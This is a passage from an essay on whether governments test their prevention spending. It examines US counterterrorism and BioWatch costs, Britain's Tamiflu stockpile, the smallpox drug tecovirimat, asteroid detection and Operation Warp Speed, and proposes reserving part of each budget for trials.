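Mueller and Stewart argue that the known plots were too few and too amateurish to support the claim that attacks are rare because security works. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) counts 54 cases since September 2001 of Islamist terrorists who planned or committed violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. There were also few plots in the months just after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place. Security may have deterred other people before they began planning, which would leave no record. But a determined attacker who gives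 up on an airport can choose a shopping street instead, so deterrence justifies the spending only if a very large number of people abandoned terrorism altogether.

Another objection is that $100 million leaves out the indirect costs of an attack. Mueller and Stewart largely accepted this. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which closed businesses and kept visitors away, they raised their estimate for a bomb of that size to $500 million. They also assumed that the new spending removed 50% of the risk. On these figures, the spending would have to stop 150 attacks a year instead of 750, still far more than anyone has reason to expect.

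The September 11 attacks also led to wars that cost far more than the attacks themselves. Security spending that prevented another such war could easily save more than it cost. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge this argument but point out that after 2001 the United States paid for both the security and the wars.

Rare, very large attacks are the most serious difficulty, because they could do more damage than all the small ones combined. Mueller and Stewart suggest that September 11 may have been an aberration. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found that an attack of that size was unusual but not outside the historical pattern. Using a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 in that period.

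Even so, that pattern does not justify $75 billion a year. A 35% chance over 40 years corresponds to about one attack every 90 years. If every such attack struck the United States and cost $200 billion, removing 45% of the risk would be worth about $1 billion a year. But deaths per attack in Clauset and Woodard's data roughly follow a power law, under which attacks at least as deadly as September 11 would kill, on average, about three and a half times as many people as September 11 did. That raises the benefit to around $3.5 billion a year. Doubling it to allow for attacks that the older security measures prevented gives $7 billion, less than a tenth of the $75 billion spent.

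Past attacks are a poor guide to nuclear terrorism, because there has never been a nuclear terrorist attack. *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* argues against Mueller that almost all experts and officials consider the danger real, and quotes a defence secretary saying that it keeps senior leaders awake at night. We can't judge from this concern whether to expect such an attack once in 30 years or once in 3,000. Mueller and Stewart's better reply is that someone who fears a nuclear bomb should pay to secure nuclear material, since guards and barriers at office buildings would do little against an atomic explosion.

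Total spending was probably much too high, but some of it was worthwhile. Mueller and Stewart think stronger cockpit doors were worth their cost. They calculate that the FBI's $3 billion a year for counter-terrorism would be justified if it prevented one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years, a rate some readers may find plausible. In their view, full-body scanners and air marshals together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme and achieve far less.

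### What Homeland Security didn't calculate

The Department of Homeland Security could have made such comparisons itself. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, finished a review of nearly two years into how the department assessed risk. The committee thought the department's methods for natural disasters were close to the state of the art, but it found no methods for terrorism good enough to support the department's decisions.

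Mueller and Stewart describe one of these methods. The department scored a possible target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A bridge with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences but none for likelihood would therefore rank above an office with 40 and 20, even though the bridge had no chance of being attacked. This built a form of probability neglect into an official procedure. Multiplying the scores would have given the bridge a total of zero.

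The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the department that a cost-benefit analysis of the body scanners was important. Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one, although the scanners were expected to cost $1.2 billion a year. When the GAO asked for a similar study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would significantly burden its resources. Mueller and Stewart thought a few analysts could have done it within a year.

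Insurers had put a price on the same danger. In 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year, which implies that the annual chance of an attack destroying it was below one in 30,000. The true chance might have been somewhat higher, because the federal government had promised to cover part of the insurers' losses. But the estimate was still usable, and the department had published nothing comparable.

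### Britain's Tamiflu stockpile

Tamiflu (oseltamivir) is a pill for treating influenza. Britain spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units of it between 2006 and 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial info and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). Spending on a second antiviral brought the total to £560 million. BBC News' *Tamiflu drug bill 'shocking waste of taxpayers' money'* reported that the government wrote off a quarter of the Tamiflu, including £74 million worth that it had to throw away because of storage problems.

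UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* noted in 2014 that pandemic influenza was the most serious danger on the government's list of national risks. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee didn't dispute that, but they were worried that experts disagreed about how well the drug worked. One of them, Richard Bacon, told reporters that the case for such a large stockpile was "based on judgment rather than on evidence", according to the South China Morning Post's *British MPs criticise millions spent stockpiling Tamiflu*.

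Randomized trials of Tamiflu had mostly been done in people with ordinary flu who were not very ill. Hardly any of them died, so the trials couldn't show whether the drug saved lives. *Cost-effectiveness of Antiviral Stockpiling and Near-Patient Testing for Potential Influenza Pandemic*, an economic model from 2008, therefore assumed that Tamiflu prevented deaths as effectively as it prevented hospital admissions. The figure for admissions came from a 2003 analysis of ten trials run by the manufacturer, eight of which had never been published in full.

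Cochrane researchers took years to get the full trial reports from Tamiflu's manufacturer. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) then reviewed the published and unpublished trials together. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It also made more people vomit. The review found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

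The review greatly weakened the original argument for the stockpile, but it did not show that the drug was useless in a pandemic. Hurt and Kelly (2016) objected in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that doctors should not use results from mild cases to decide how to treat severe ones.

For severe cases, doctors had only observational studies, which compare patients who happened to receive the drug with others who didn't. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Penttinen and Catchpole, 2016) discusses pooled hospital data from the 2009 pandemic, in which treated patients had 19% lower odds of dying. But some patients may die soon after reaching hospital, before they can take the drug, and counting them as untreated makes the drug look better than it is.

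Wolkewitz and Schumacher (2016), in *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A*, corrected for this in data on 1,391 British patients. The apparent effect on the death rate disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include a useful benefit or a serious harm. Treated patients still left hospital about three days sooner. A later comparison of 11,073 patients, *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization*, again favoured the drug, with a death rate 1.8 percentage points lower among those treated early.

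Randomized evidence for the sickest patients did not arrive until 2026. In March, Sandercock (2026), who chairs the committee that monitors the RECOVERY trial's data, noted that a systematic review had found only weak evidence on deaths, from 74 patients. In June, the international trial REMAP-CAP presented results for 443 people whose influenza was so severe that they needed organ support. UMC Utrecht, which sponsors the trial in Europe, reported that Tamiflu didn't help them and may have increased deaths. Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* says that Australian intensive care units were advised to pause its use in critically ill patients before the results were public.

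ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu “Pre-Release”* (2026) points out that this doesn't settle the matter for patients who are less ill or who take the drug earlier. The RECOVERY trial is still recruiting hospital patients with influenza of any severity, and its organisers say that a major unrecognised harm is possible but would be very surprising. Britain began buying Tamiflu in bulk twenty years ago, and nobody knows yet whether it would save many lives in a pandemic.

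### When insurance goes unused

Britain may still have been right to buy the drug, even though much of the stockpile expired unused. Most fire insurance policies also expire without a claim. A fair judgment of the purchase depends on what ministers could have known at the time, not on whether a severe pandemic came.

A rough calculation shows how the purchase could have been sensible. Suppose the chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people in British hospitals is 1% a year, and the pills keep for ten years. The chance of such a pandemic before they expire is then about 10%, so nine times out of ten the stockpile will look like a waste. At £1 million per life, roughly what the health service pays, the £424 million stockpile has to save 424 lives on average to be worth buying. That means saving about 4,400 of the 100,000 if the pandemic happens.

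How many it would save depends on the drug. With no trial evidence on pandemic deaths, the researchers behind *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, a model of the same kind of stockpile, relied on the pooled hospital data. They converted the odds ratio into a relative risk:

relative risk = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p + p × odds ratio)

Here p is the death rate without the drug, about 10% for hospital patients. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives a relative risk of 0.83, so the drug would prevent about 17% of deaths, or 17,000 in this example. The purchase would therefore be worthwhile if the drug had at least a one-in-four chance of working that well. Ministers in 2006 could reasonably have believed that it did. They would have needed more confidence if they had expected a mild pandemic like that of 2009, which killed fewer than 500 people in Britain.

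By the same calculation, a reliable trial beforehand would have been worth up to £212 million. If ministers thought the chance was one in two, they were right to buy, but there was also an even chance that the trial would have shown that they should keep the £424 million.

A trial needs about 4,300 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8.3%, by the earlier formula for trial sizes, or about twice as many if the death rate is half as high. In 2020 the RECOVERY trial enrolled more than 10,000 Covid patients in about three months, with an initial grant of around £2 million. Influenza spreads more slowly than Covid did that spring, so an influenza trial might have taken several winters. Ministers could have bought the first stockpile, then started the trial and used its result to decide whether to replace the pills when they expired.

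### The smallpox drug

In 2011, the American government agreed to pay more than $400 million for about two million courses of the smallpox drug tecovirimat, sold as TPOXX. The FDA approved the drug in 2018 under its Animal Rule. Researchers had tested it on monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus. Most of the treated animals survived, while nearly all the untreated ones died. Researchers tested the drug's safety in healthy volunteers.

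Mpox, the human disease caused by monkeypox virus, spread around the world in 2022, which let researchers test tecovirimat on patients. The PALM007 trial randomly assigned 597 people with mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to the drug or a placebo. Sores healed in about the same time in both groups, and 1.7% of the participants died, with no sign that the drug affected the death rate. A separate trial, STOMP, tested the drug against a milder strain of the virus in several countries. It stopped enrolling patients in late 2024 because the drug was not speeding up their recovery.

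These results are disappointing but don't show whether tecovirimat would work against smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected. PALM007 had only about ten deaths, too few to detect even a large effect on survival. Treatment also started later than in the main monkey studies, where researchers began it about four days after infection. People with mpox usually seek help once they have a rash, a week or more after infection. In a smallpox attack, doctors could treat some people soon after they were exposed.

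The trials should still lower officials' confidence. The monkeys had the same virus as the patients, yet their dramatic recovery did not predict the results in people. The United States also has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so a drug of doubtful value matters less. These are reasons to buy fewer courses, or to add a drug that works in a different way, but not to give up on treatment.

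### BioWatch

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the Bush administration wanted early warning of a biological attack. BioWatch, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2003, draws air through filters in more than 30 American cities. Technicians collect the filters, usually once a day, and take them to a laboratory to look for the DNA of dangerous microbes. Officials may not learn of an attack until a day and a half after the release. The programme has cost around $80 million a year.

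Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch produced 149 positive results, none of them from an attack. The Department of Homeland Security objected to calling them false alarms, because the equipment had often detected real bacteria that occur naturally in the environment. The distinction hardly matters to a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a station. By the rule of three, probably no more than about 2% of alerts signal an attack, so officials have good reason to hesitate at the next one.

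In 2015 the GAO criticized the department for paying for several tests of BioWatch's equipment without ever specifying what size or type of attack the equipment needed to detect. The department could measure how much anthrax a sampler picked up in a test chamber, but could not tell from this whether the network would detect an attack on Chicago. This criticism is separate from the absence of attacks, which is no more a failure of BioWatch than the absence of a severe pandemic was a failure of Tamiflu.

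Auditors did save a lot of money on the planned replacement. The department wanted automatic detectors that would analyse the air on the spot, and in 2011 it estimated that they would cost $5.8 billion over their lifetime. In 2012 the GAO urged the department to reconsider whether it needed them and to look at the alternatives. The department cancelled the purchase in 2014.

A later attempt to replace BioWatch also had problems. In 2021 the GAO warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could set off the new sensors. That year the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that BioWatch covered fewer than half the states. The original system was still running in the mid-2020s, and in 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the office in charge of it and moving the office's work elsewhere in the department.

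### Asteroids and Covid vaccines

Some kinds of prevention are easier to check. In 1998 NASA accepted a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. Astronomers can estimate how many they have missed from how often they rediscover known ones. If a new search finds 100 large asteroids and 95 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. NASA reached its goal a little late, around 2010.

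In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder goal, to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By then NASA had found only about 40%. Because the target was measurable, the shortfall was easy to see, and supporters of a new space telescope could argue for it by showing how much of the gap it would close.

NASA also tested a way to deflect asteroids before anyone needed it. DART, the 2022 mission that hit a small asteroid, cost about $325 million. NASA had said beforehand that the mission would succeed if it changed the asteroid's orbital period by at least 73 seconds, and the actual change was about 33 minutes. NASA can't tell from one asteroid how others would react, since some are solid and others are loose piles of rubble. But it had a clearer standard for success than the department that ran BioWatch ever had.

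Chevalier estimates that asteroid defence gets too little money by official standards. Counter-terrorism had much more money and much weaker checks, so strict scrutiny and large budgets evidently don't always go together.

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, shows how a government can spend early without lowering its standard of proof. In July 2020 it agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, but only if the FDA authorised it. It took more of the risk with other companies, paying them to build factories and make doses while their trials were still under way. The FDA had said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases. Pfizer tested its vaccine on about 44,000 people and Moderna on about 30,000, and each vaccine prevented around 95% of cases.

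The programme also promised up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca and up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and its partner GSK, but neither vaccine was ever authorised in the United States. The government had planned for such losses, which put its money at risk but not the public's health. Waiting to see which vaccine worked before making any would have delayed supply by months, when thousands of people were dying every day.

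Warp Speed could run trials quickly because the virus was widespread. A government that buys vaccine for a pandemic that hasn't begun can't run such trials yet, but it can prepare them. Since 2012, Britain's health research agency has funded pandemic studies that are kept designed and approved so they can start when patients appear. This costs very little compared with a stockpile.

### Tests that officials could have run

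For each of the weaker programmes, somebody could have done a useful test years earlier:

| Programme | Available test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Body scanners | The cost-benefit analysis that the GAO wanted | Mueller and Stewart found no sign of one |
| Tamiflu | A large trial in hospital patients during ordinary winters | Doctors relied on observational studies for two decades |
| Tecovirimat | A trial in central Africa, where mpox was common long before 2022 | PALM007 began in October 2022 |
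| BioWatch | Tests against a stated size and type of attack | The department tested the equipment without setting the requirement |

Homeland Security's analysis would have cost almost nothing. The drug trials were more difficult, and researchers running an mpox trial in the DRC had to deal with poor roads and armed conflict. But the tests were cheap compared with the purchases. Spending even £10 million on a Tamiflu trial would have added about 2% to the cost of the British stockpile.

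Part of the explanation is that nobody involved had much reason to pay for a trial. A manufacturer with a large government contract can only lose from a trial that might fail. Officials who have already bought a drug don't gain from learning that it is useless, and voters rarely ask. Governments had also made Tamiflu harder to test by recommending it before testing it in hospital patients, because doctors may feel unable to withhold a drug that official guidelines recommend. The RECOVERY trial's *Oseltamivir for influenza* (2024) had to reassure doctors that they could leave some patients untreated, because the guidelines depended on observational studies that "may be inaccurate".

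Urgency is a better excuse, but only for a limited time. In the autumn of 2001, officials had reason to expect more attacks and no time for careful studies. That can justify a year or two of untested spending, but not the lack of a cost-benefit analysis for scanners that airports began to install widely in 2010.

### Spending more and checking more

Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Their argument is compatible with the complaint about weak scrutiny, and even with Mueller and Stewart's conclusion that one kind of prevention got far too much money. The United States could have paid for the $400 billion package, which works out at $40 billion a year, with just over half of the $75 billion a year it added to domestic security spending.

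Weak scrutiny also makes the argument for a larger budget less convincing. Shulman and Thornley's package includes national wastewater monitoring. After more than ten years of running BioWatch, an earlier national system to detect pathogens, the department responsible couldn't say what it would detect. Wastewater monitoring has a better record, since it has tracked Covid and found traces of polio in New York and London. But a legislator who remembers BioWatch could reasonably ask for proof that it works in ten cities before paying for the whole country.

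Governments should fund some prevention before it has been tested, because some dangers arrive before the results do. They could decide how much proof to require each time they pay. The first purchase could rest on expert judgement, with around 1% of the budget set aside for testing, and officials would have to produce the results before anyone renewed the programme. This rule suits stockpiles well because drugs and vaccines expire and have to be bought again. If governments spent $40 billion a year on prevention, 1% would be $400 million, more than the total cost of DART, NASA's asteroid deflection test.

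Auditors can't enforce such a rule alone. The National Audit Office examined the Tamiflu purchases after the government had spent the money, and Mueller and Stewart found no press coverage of the National Research Council's criticism of Homeland Security. A finance ministry or a legislature has more power because it can refuse to fund the next purchase.
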